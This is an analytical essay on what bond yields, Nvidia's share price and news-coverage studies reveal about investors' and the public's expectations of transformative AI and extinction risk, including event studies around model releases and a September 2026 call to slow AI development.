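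When the post came out, long-term real interest rates were low. The American 30-year rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, having been below zero that March, and in autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues had no real rate above 5% in their data. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used low interest rates in the same way.

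In the later paper, Chow and colleagues test for a link between growth and interest rates by comparing rates with professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Even with that weaker relationship, going from 2% growth to 30% would add about 15 points to real rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

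Their evidence about death is more indirect. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But they don't measure how interest rates change when a whole society fears extinction, and the economists found almost no research on that.

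Real rates have since risen. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He attributed the rise mostly to central banks' fight against inflation, though he thought companies' borrowing for data centres was probably contributing. He thought the rate still showed that investors don't confidently expect 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%, which would itself be astonishing.

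Interest rates have the same limit as evidence about extinction. If every investor shared Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade, or a little over 1% a year, the real rate should be about one percentage point higher. Halperin says long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic for other reasons. The median AI expert's estimate of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add about 0.04 points. Interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group don't expect near-certain doom or utopia in the next few years, but they can't show whether the median expert, the median superforecaster or even Hubinger is right.

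### Can anyone profit from being right?

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that lithium was a fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. The government had kept this secret, but some investors evidently knew or guessed, and could profit by buying shares in lithium producers. This is why economists take market prices seriously even on subjects few people understand.

Someone who expects AI to end the world or make everyone rich is in a worse position than those investors, because by the time he is proved right, he will be either dead or too rich for the winnings to matter. He can spend his savings now, but one person's spending won't affect the market for US government bonds.

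He could still profit earlier if other investors came to agree with him. Suppose a 30-year inflation-linked bond makes its whole payment at the end, and its yield (the yearly return from buying it at today's price) rises from 2.75% to 3.75%. Its price falls by about 25%, and anyone who had bet against it can collect the profit immediately. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could make at least $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

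An investor who bets against the market needs other investors to come round in time. A fund manager who bets on something ten years away may lose his clients after two bad years. A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the appendix to the 2023 post, adds that professional traders mostly invest other people's money, and that nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so they can advise clients to take a holiday instead of investing.

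This is a strong objection to using interest rates to measure extinction risk. It is a weaker defence of people who expect explosive growth, because that growth would show up in company accounts and official statistics, giving investors years of evidence to trade on.

People may also respond to the prospect of AI by saving *more*. An office worker who thinks there is a fair chance that AI will take his job has good reason to put money aside, even if he also thinks that it might make him rich. Chow and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a term for uncertainty:

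r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var(g)

If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by two percentage points. A disaster that destroys much of the world's wealth but leaves survivors should also lower rates, because people save to prepare for it. So if investors feared both extinction and lesser catastrophes, the two fears could partly cancel out in interest rates, much as growth and extinction risk do in share prices.

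Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth consists of more of the same goods, people soon have enough and see little point in saving. But if AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save as much as they can to pay for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, but not the link between extinction risk and interest rates.

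They answer a related objection, that AI may enrich only a few people, by pointing out that the rich have most of the money in the market and so the most influence on the interest rate. They also argue that ageing populations, longer retirements and the other usual influences on the rate would hardly matter next to growth of 30% a year. This argument is convincing for 30% growth, but it doesn't help us judge whether investors expect 4% or 5%.

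### What bonds did when new models came out

Another approach is to look at how interest rates change when there is news about AI, rather than how high they are. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses an event study, which compares prices around a piece of news with what they would have been without it. The paper's latest version, from July 2026, covers the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

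Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on either side. They started before the release because outsiders often can try a model early. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and they used a regression to separate the effects of the releases. To see how often chance would produce similar results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

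Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, which is large for so big a market. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time for the shorter period and 13% for the longer one. A second test, which shifts the bond data in time and makes weaker assumptions about when companies release models, gives 8% and 15%. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that yields fall around releases.

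Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from the site Metaculus to sort the releases. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came around the releases that made AI seem closer. For those, the corrected figure for the shorter period is 0.7%, while the other 13 had no reliable effect.

If Chow and colleagues are right about how AI affects interest rates, news that transformative AI is closer should make yields rise, not fall. In a simple version of the standard model, to explain the fall, the average release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lower the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance. It would be very strange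 if investors had watched AI improve for three years and concluded that annual growth would be 1.5 points lower.

Changes in the risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone shouldn't affect their relative price. But ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years and over, though this result is only marginally significant.

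Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The economist Caleb Maresca suggests that AI might enrich shareholders while threatening the incomes of people who hold safe bonds, who would then save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that gains from AI go mostly to the wealthy, who save much of any extra money and so push interest rates down.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) offer a third explanation, based on the government's finances. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, and the government becomes better able to pay its debts. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt, provided Congress didn't use the money for tax cuts. If investors thought the government had become a safer borrower, insurance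 against its default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of that.

Theory is little help in choosing between these explanations. In an earlier model of Maresca's, people rush to own assets before transformative AI arrives, which drives one-year interest rates up to 10–16%, according to Blockworks. Maresca has therefore given plausible reasons for rates to rise sharply and for them to fall. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields have also moved both ways, falling around releases of closed models and rising around releases of models that anyone can download.

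The bond study therefore weakens the argument from low interest rates. If news of better AI lowers rates, for whatever reason, low rates don't show that investors expect little from AI. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take seriously the possibility of broad effects on the economy. Nobody can infer a probability of disaster from bond yields while economists disagree about whether fear of disaster would raise or lower them.

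Andrews and Farboodi applied the same method to Nvidia's shares and to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Apart from short periods early on, both behaved roughly the same around the releases as around random dates. Nvidia's share price is so volatile that 30 releases might not reveal a moderate effect. Still, the releases that seem to have moved one of the world's largest bond markets had no clear effect on the share price that people cite most often as a verdict on AI.

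### Overpriced and dangerous

Sceptics often talk about an AI bubble as though it would settle the question of danger. But shares can be overpriced or not, and AI can be dangerous or not, which gives four combinations:

| | AI cannot cause a catastrophe | AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **AI shares are overpriced** | Investors lose money on a disappointing product | Investors lose money, and the models remain dangerous |
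| **AI shares are not overpriced** | AI earns large profits and people keep it under control | AI earns large profits until something goes badly wrong |

There is a serious case that the shares are overpriced. In Nvidia's latest quarter, the largest cloud companies spent about three and a half times as much on its products as Anthropic made in revenue over roughly the same period. The comparison omits OpenAI's revenue and the cloud companies' own AI revenue, but also their spending on buildings, electricity and other suppliers' chips. At its closing price on 19 November, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price need revenue to keep growing fast for years, and much of it to become profit.

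Investment in AI is large enough to affect whole economies. Estevao (2026) reports in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that American investment in computing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and that growth would have been markedly weaker without AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that spending on this scale makes sense only if the companies expect very fast economic growth, though with great uncertainty. Either data centre builders are much more optimistic than bond investors, or interest rates are a poor guide to what bond investors think. A crash could be severe if the builders are wrong.

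Share prices could crash because AI turned out to be weaker than investors had hoped, which would be some reassurance about its dangers. But they could also crash because a dozen companies had built excellent models and competed until none of them made much money. Investors would lose just as much, and dangerous models would be more numerous and more widely held. A fall in prices alone doesn't show which has happened.

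Internet use kept growing after a crash of this kind. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index, which held many internet companies, lost almost 80% of its value. Cisco, which had briefly been the most valuable company in the world, lost more than 80%. It made the equipment that carries internet traffic and, like Nvidia, sold to the companies building the new technology. Investors were right that the internet would transform commerce, but wrong about how soon and about which companies would profit. About half of American adults were online in 2000, and more than four fifths were by 2015.

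The internet also remained dangerous while share prices were falling. In July 2001, well into the crash, a program called Code Red spread by itself to more than 350,000 computers in less than a day. Anyone who took the falling Nasdaq as a sign that the internet was a fad, and so nothing to worry about, would have been wrong about both its future and its dangers.

Halperin thinks AI could quite plausibly resemble the late 1990s, with fast growth and large revenues but nothing close to 30% growth in the next five years. He also thinks a much greater acceleration is possible later, perhaps in 20 years.

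An AI crash might slow the technology more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Much of the fibre-optic cable that companies laid in the 1990s was still useful a decade later, but AI chips go out of date within a few years, and training each new generation of models takes fresh money. Anyone who fears recursive self-improvement might therefore welcome a crash. But a company short of cash might dismiss its safety researchers before its salespeople, and bankrupt data centres might sell their chips cheaply to buyers who care less about safety. Models people had already downloaded would keep working whatever happened to Nvidia's shares.

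## How share prices moved on AI news and AI warnings

### Separating the news from everything else

Share prices change every day, so a fall after a warning may have nothing to do with the warning. An event study begins by estimating how a share would have moved without the news. The usual method is to measure how strongly the share has responded to the whole market in the past, and subtract that response:

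abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β, or beta, is the share's typical percentage move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift, which is small enough to ignore over one day. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025* reports a beta of 2.247 for Nvidia. If the market falls by 1% and Nvidia by 3%, the market accounts for about 2.2 points of Nvidia's fall, and the other 0.8 points need another explanation.

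That remainder includes the effects of the news under study and of everything else that affected Nvidia that day. Andrews and Farboodi could average over 30 model releases, so that unrelated causes partly cancelled out, but a study of a single day can't do this. It helps to check whether the shares that fell are the ones the news should have hurt, and whether the event behind each rival explanation was new to investors. Prices already reflect what investors expect, so a rise in interest rates that everyone saw coming should have little effect when it happens.

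Applying Nvidia's 2026 beta to earlier years gives only a rough estimate. Subtracting the market's move also removes some of Nvidia's own decline, because Nvidia is large enough that its fall lowers the S&P 500.

### DeepSeek and the fear of cheap AI

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that did about as well as one of OpenAI's best on tests of mathematics and programming. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. The S&P 500 fell about 1.5% that day, which accounts for little more than three of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost.

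Investors feared that companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they could train good models so cheaply. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Nvidia's shares had risen in the week since R1's release. OpenAI and its partners had just announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Many investors probably noticed DeepSeek only at the weekend, when its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. An event study covering only the first few days after the release would have found that R1 was good news for Nvidia.

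Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. Optimists argued that people would use far more AI if it cost less, and so need more chips. Nvidia's sales have so far supported this argument. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to 26 October 2025, 62% more than a year earlier.

The release of R1 made a powerful model cheap and available to everyone, including criminals, so it probably increased the danger from AI, if it had any effect on it.

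### Strong results and falling shares

Nvidia announced those results on 19 November 2025, and its shares fell anyway. They had already lost 3.6% on 13 November. The Independent attributed that fall to worries that AI shares had become too expensive and that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, might not cut interest rates in December. Traders put the chance of a cut at about 52%, down from nearly 70% a week earlier. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% that day. A share with Nvidia's beta would normally fall about 3.8% on such a day, so the market-wide drop accounts for all of Nvidia's loss.

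Edwards (2025), in *Why Nvidia is being punished for delivering a blockbuster earnings report*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.15% on 20 November and about another 3% by the middle of the next morning, although its results had beaten expectations. He offers two explanations, neither of which concerns whether AI is safe. He suggests that many shareholders were selling to take profits, since the shares had risen by more than 31% that year. He also points to interest rates. Unemployment had gone up, traders now thought a December rate cut much more likely, and the rest of the market steadied. That helps explain why other shares recovered, but not why Nvidia's didn't, since lower rates should help Nvidia too.

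In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a fictional memo from 2028 that described mass unemployment and a stock market crash caused by AI. It included invented Bloomberg headlines about real companies. Those companies' shares plummeted the following Monday, according to Aspan in *Nvidia earnings, AI fan-fic, and the week in markets*. The memo was a thought experiment and reported no actual events. It may have led some investors to think about a harm they had been ignoring, while others may just have wanted to sell before everyone else did.

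Nvidia again reported excellent results that Wednesday, with revenue up 73% to $68.1 billion. The shares hardly moved at first, then fell more than 5% on Thursday 26 February. Oreskovic (2026), in *Wall Street's beef with Nvidia's blowout earnings*, blames the fall on doubts about how long the largest cloud companies can keep spending. Five of them provided more than half of Nvidia's revenue and were planning to invest nearly $700 billion that year. The memo may have made investors more nervous, but nobody can separate its effect on Nvidia from that of the results.

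Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Aspan that investors feared both that spending on AI would never pay off and that AI would work so well that it would destroy existing businesses, such as the software companies Salesforce and Workday. Either fear can bring the market down, but the second should hurt Workday's shares much more than Nvidia's.

### Monday 14 September 2026

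Amodei published his call for a slower pace on a Saturday, so American investors could first trade on it on Monday 14 September. In early trading, the Philadelphia chip index, which follows large semiconductor companies, was down 6% and Nvidia was down 3.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. Mint's *US market crash* gives Nvidia's low as $209, a fall of 4.3%. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 2.6%, according to Global News' *AI stocks drop as tech companies call to slow down development*.

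The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that Nvidia closed 3.36% lower and the chip index 5.86% lower. These losses were close to the early figures for chip shares. The wider market recovered much more of its loss. AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* reports that the Nasdaq had been down 1.3% but finished down 0.6%, while the S&P 500 lost 0.5%.

The market's fall accounts for about 1.1 points of Nvidia's fall and leaves 2.3 points unexplained, which is not very unusual for such a volatile share. If the unexplained part of Nvidia's daily moves has a standard deviation of two points, an unexplained fall at least this large would happen on about one day in eight. The chip index's fall is much better evidence that something had happened. Even if chip shares as a group were as sensitive to the market as Nvidia is, nearly five points of the index's fall would still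 be unexplained.

Investors had other worries besides Amodei. According to The Business Times' *US stocks*, the yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023. Brent crude oil rose 1% to $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a major pipeline. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also mentions a report of high inflation from the previous Friday. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday at 88% to 92%.

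By Monday, investors had had a day to react to the inflation report, and a rate rise that they thought about 90% likely could not surprise them much. The jump in bond yields is a better rival explanation, because AI companies have been borrowing heavily to build data centres and higher yields make that borrowing more expensive.

But higher yields can't explain which shares rose. More S&P 500 companies rose than fell. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, rose 5.5%, the design software company Autodesk 7.8% and Adobe 5.3%. AP explains that such companies had fallen earlier because investors expected AI-powered competitors to undercut them. Workday, which had suffered from the same fear in February, rallied too. Slower progress in AI is a reason to buy shares in Workday, unlike expensive oil or higher interest rates. Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness,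 Treasury Yield Pressure* adds that computer security companies gained because the warnings suggested more demand for protection against AI attacks.

In La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 9/15/2026* (2026), the Associated Press attributed Tuesday's losses to oil and bond yields alone. The S&P 500 fell 0.4%, about as much as on Monday, but the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies and the Russell 2000 index of smaller ones each fell about twice as much as on Monday. Oil and interest rates hurt companies of every kind, whereas Monday's losses were concentrated in AI stocks.

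Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo on Monday, but this fall is harder to interpret because Altman had also postponed OpenAI's IPO that weekend. SoftBank must now wait longer to turn its stake into cash, which would have hurt its shares even if Amodei had written nothing.

### Slower spending or fear of extinction?

Analysts explained the falls mostly in financial terms. Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the Swiss bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the leases, debts and electricity contracts if the AI race slowed down. Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank said that investors have priced AI and chip shares for both strong demand and relentless progress, so even a possible delay can make them sell. Adam Crisafulli of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge observed in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* that the worst losses were among companies that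 supply AI infrastructure. Those companies would lose the most if Amodei got the slowdown he wanted, whether or not he was right about the danger.

Fear of extinction should instead have made the future profits of both Intuit and Nvidia less valuable, so it doesn't explain why investors would pay 5.5% more for Intuit. If that fear had caused the entire fall in the S&P 500, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of near-term extinction by only about half a percentage point. They may have raised it by less, or not at all, but the effect of a smaller change would be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

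One analyst, Giuseppe Sette of the research firm Reflexivity, took the danger seriously. He told Bloomberg that something big must have frightened Amodei, Altman and Musk into a rare agreement, and guessed that somebody had stopped it just before disaster. He still expected no major slowdown, because China was in the race. An investor who agreed with him on both points could be very worried about AI and still keep chip shares.

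The fall on 14 September counts against the simplest form of the marketing claim, that frightening people about AI makes AI shares more valuable. Even SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, lost 2% after Musk agreed with Amodei. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed then, and investors could have valued Anthropic more highly while selling shares in its suppliers. Amodei had also said that AI was becoming extremely powerful and asked for it to be slowed down, so a negative reaction to the request may have hidden a favourable reaction to the claim. A warning that didn't ask for a slowdown would be a better test.

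The fall also doesn't refute Burry's charge that the warnings are a cover for slowing growth. Investors who believed him would have had just as good a reason to sell, because slowing growth at the AI companies would be bad for Nvidia.

### The recovery and the November crash

Deutsche Bank told clients that day that it was hard to imagine companies voluntarily stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead. Investors soon seemed to agree. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates that week, and shares rallied on Thursday, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day* (2026). By 22 September the Nasdaq was at a record high, 3.5% above its level before the essay. The Business Times attributed recent gains in chip shares to the popularity of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse. Nvidia closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, about 13% above its 14 September close.

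Amodei had not withdrawn his warning. If investors sold in September because they expected companies to buy fewer chips, they could buy again once that looked unlikely, without judging how serious the danger was.

Nvidia's shares fell 16.3% between 6 October and 4 November, while the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. They fell almost 8% more during trading on 5 November, without any news from the company. International Business Times lists several possible causes, including Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which might slow the building of data centres, and chips stranded in Hong Kong while Chinese buyers waited for import licences.

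Early figures for a share-price move can be misleading. When Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% that morning, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Headed for Its 7th Straight Daily Decline* (2026) reports that they closed only 4.4% down.

On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue about $7 billion above market expectations and forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*. Its shares rose that evening but lost the gain the next day. On Friday 20 November they fell 14%, to about 47% below their October peak, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, citing The Wall Street Journal.

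The whole market fell heavily that Friday, with the Nasdaq down 5.3%. Nvidia was also under investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission over whether it had misled investors, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks Nearly 6% to New 52-Week Low*. The Wall Street Journal blamed opposition to data centres, the change of chief executive and worries about AI-related cyberattacks, which made investors doubt the profit forecasts. One of the suggested causes was therefore a danger from AI, but it concerned investors because it might reduce profits.

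By 1 December the shares had recovered to $156.67, about a quarter above their close on 20 November, according to finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026). Nvidia had meanwhile reinstated Huang, according to finanzen.at's *Move Over, Nvidia* (2026). A warning that AI might soon take over the internet had cost Nvidia's shareholders about 3%, which they regained within weeks. They lost far more that autumn amid elections, scandal and doubts about spending, while Nvidia was selling more chips than ever.

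## Studies of news coverage and online debate

Most people learn about AI's dangers and Nvidia's profits from the news or social media. Several research groups have tallied what journalists write about AI, and others have analysed how people argue about it.

A count of articles measures how prominent a subject is, not how much it influences anyone. It gives an article read by a thousand people the same weight as one read by a million, and it may count an article that mocks the fear of extinction as a mention of it. Researchers need experiments and surveys to find out what readers come to believe.

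### British news before ChatGPT

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, published by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in December 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT, examined eight months of reporting on AI by six mainstream British news outlets. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) gives the main figures. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government sources.

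Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems its sellers said it would solve. The complaint that reporters believe whatever the industry tells them was therefore first about sales claims, years before the news regularly covered extinction.

The study also found that 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. In spring 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cited this figure while arguing that the hype and the panic come from the same people, but didn't mention that the figure was more than four years old. In 2018 Musk was both selling cars with self-driving features and warning about AI, and the figure can't show which of the two the journalists were writing about.

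### Which harms got coverage from 2022 to 2024

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined a much larger sample of 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to assign each one to one or more categories of effect. GPT-4o identified 16,312 such articles, or 38% of the sample.

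| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and disinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,200 articles mentioned an existential risk, less than 3% of the articles about AI in the sample. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in nearly twice as many. So until late 2024 the press covered extinction much less than most of the harms it supposedly distracts from, with the environment as the clear exception. This doesn't refute the distraction claim, because those harms might have had more coverage if nobody had talked about extinction.

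Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of their articles versus 6.8%) and the environment much less often (0.7% versus 2.4%).

The percentages are rough. The researchers checked 1,060 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found that it had put 14.6% of the effects in a plainly wrong category, an error rate that matters for a category as small as 7%. They also failed to download about three quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. Financial newspapers usually charge their readers, so the sample probably contains too few of their articles.

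Allaham and colleagues compared AI harms only with one another and didn't count stories about earnings or share prices, so their results can't show whether news coverage gives more space to AI as a stock-market story than to AI safety.

Business news and news of AI's dangers also overlap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists the sources of 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI. Among American outlets, Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider published the most of these articles. Together with CNBC, Benzinga, Fox Business and Quartz, they published 39% of the American articles. Readers of the business press evidently hear about AI's harms, though perhaps mostly those that affect companies.

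### Nvidia's results on the calendar

Nvidia announces the date of its results in advance and publishes them after the American stock market closes. Analysts publish their forecasts before then, so an editor can plan one article about what to expect, another about the results, and a third the next day about how the share price moved.

Every large listed company reports quarterly results, and most people ignore them. Nvidia's became general news once investors began to treat the company as a stand-in for the whole AI boom. Four times a year, reporters can ask whether the boom is over and get what looks like an answer the same evening. The answer is easy to report because they can compare Nvidia's revenue with what analysts expected. But nobody publishes a forecast of how many computers AI agents will break into next quarter, so reporters can't compare the actual number with expectations.

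News about AI's dangers comes at irregular times, often when a company chooses to release it. For example, editors could not have known to reserve space in July for the attack on Hugging Face.

None of these studies measures whether this regularity gives the market framing an advantage over safety stories. A fixed reporting date probably guarantees Nvidia some coverage each quarter, but a surprising event can attract far more, as Coxon's resignation did. A researcher could test for an advantage by comparing the number of safety stories in weeks when Nvidia reports earnings with the number in other weeks.

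A study of news coverage would have to decide how to treat stories about both AI risk and the stock market, such as The Wall Street Journal's report attributing the fall in Nvidia's stock on 20 November partly to worries about cyberattacks.

News about AI safety could also come out on a regular schedule. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be required to report AI incidents. If a regulator published the totals every quarter, journalists could plan for the release and compare each total with the previous one.

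### Did fear of extinction crowd out other harms?

If the distraction claim is right, people who work on present harms should get less attention and money when talk of extinction increases. An AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to the people who fear extinction, looked for such a drop in late 2023, after that spring's open letters.

The researcher used Google search data from January 2022 onwards for 14 subjects, critics and organisations concerned mainly with present harms, and a statistical model to estimate how searches for each changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for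 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1.

On the whole this counts against the distraction claim. But the two that rose are a critic and a campaign group, and the two that fell are subjects, so perhaps the argument about extinction made the critics better known without doing much for their causes. Four results are too few to establish that, and copyright covers much besides AI. Searches for both subjects were also higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months before. The model is also weak because it assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both searches about extinction and searches about other harms.

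Money is a better test than searches, because campaigners can't hire people with attention alone. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may have been planned before the warnings.

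The political evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

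These data are still good evidence that the warnings of 2023 did not cause a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms. But they are a poor guide to 2026, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and a slow loss of funding would have shown up only after the data end. Researchers could repeat the search analysis for the warnings of September 2026 and, in a year or two, the comparison of grants.

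### How people argue about AI

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, also doubt that worries about AI compete with one another, and suggest that concern about one risk may even increase concern about others. They base this on other researchers' work, since their own study was about how people make sense of AI.

The researchers collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A program grouped words that appear in similar contexts into topics, such as venture capital, bias and existential risk. The researchers then used the topics in 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI. Some interviews took place in 2021 and others in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

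An interview study describes three main debates about AI: whether developers should build knowledge into it by hand or let it emerge from data, whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. When interviewees discussed the ethics of AI, they tended to talk about its benefits or its risks but not both.

People in these debates interpret new things through ready-made frames, such as "marketing ploy". Anthis and colleagues observe that anyone who wants to dismiss hype or fearmongering can use this frame, and that it may be especially effective since the scandal at Theranos, a company that exaggerated what its blood tests could do. One interviewee, whom they call Sergio, used the phrase for the idea of AI as a coworker and said he stops listening when people use words like "catastrophic". People can call a claim a marketing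 ploy without knowing anything about it, so the phrase's popularity is not evidence that it is accurate.

Frames also simplify warnings, which can make them backfire. Someone may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly. If investors remember only the first half, the warning becomes a reason to invest. Anthis and colleagues cite Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Nobody suspects Yudkowsky of trying to promote OpenAI. His case supports Serazio's mild version of the marketing claim, that a warning can help sell AI, and shows why this effect is poor evidence that the speaker meant to sell it.

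Word counts also can't show which meaning readers took from a term that has two. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that many technical terms in AI benefit from their everyday meanings. "Alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, but in practice it may mean only that a model scored well on a narrow substitute for them. If a critic objects, the developer can retreat to the technical meaning.

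In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find exactly where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They studied long interviews, mostly about science and technology, from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI's effects and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

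The researchers traced each contradiction to its root disagreements. On average, 40.1% of these were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. The guests disagreed about facts comparatively little, given that facts made up 38.6% of the premises.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from the worst failures. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he points out that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine and says that humanity would get no second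 chance after a failure.

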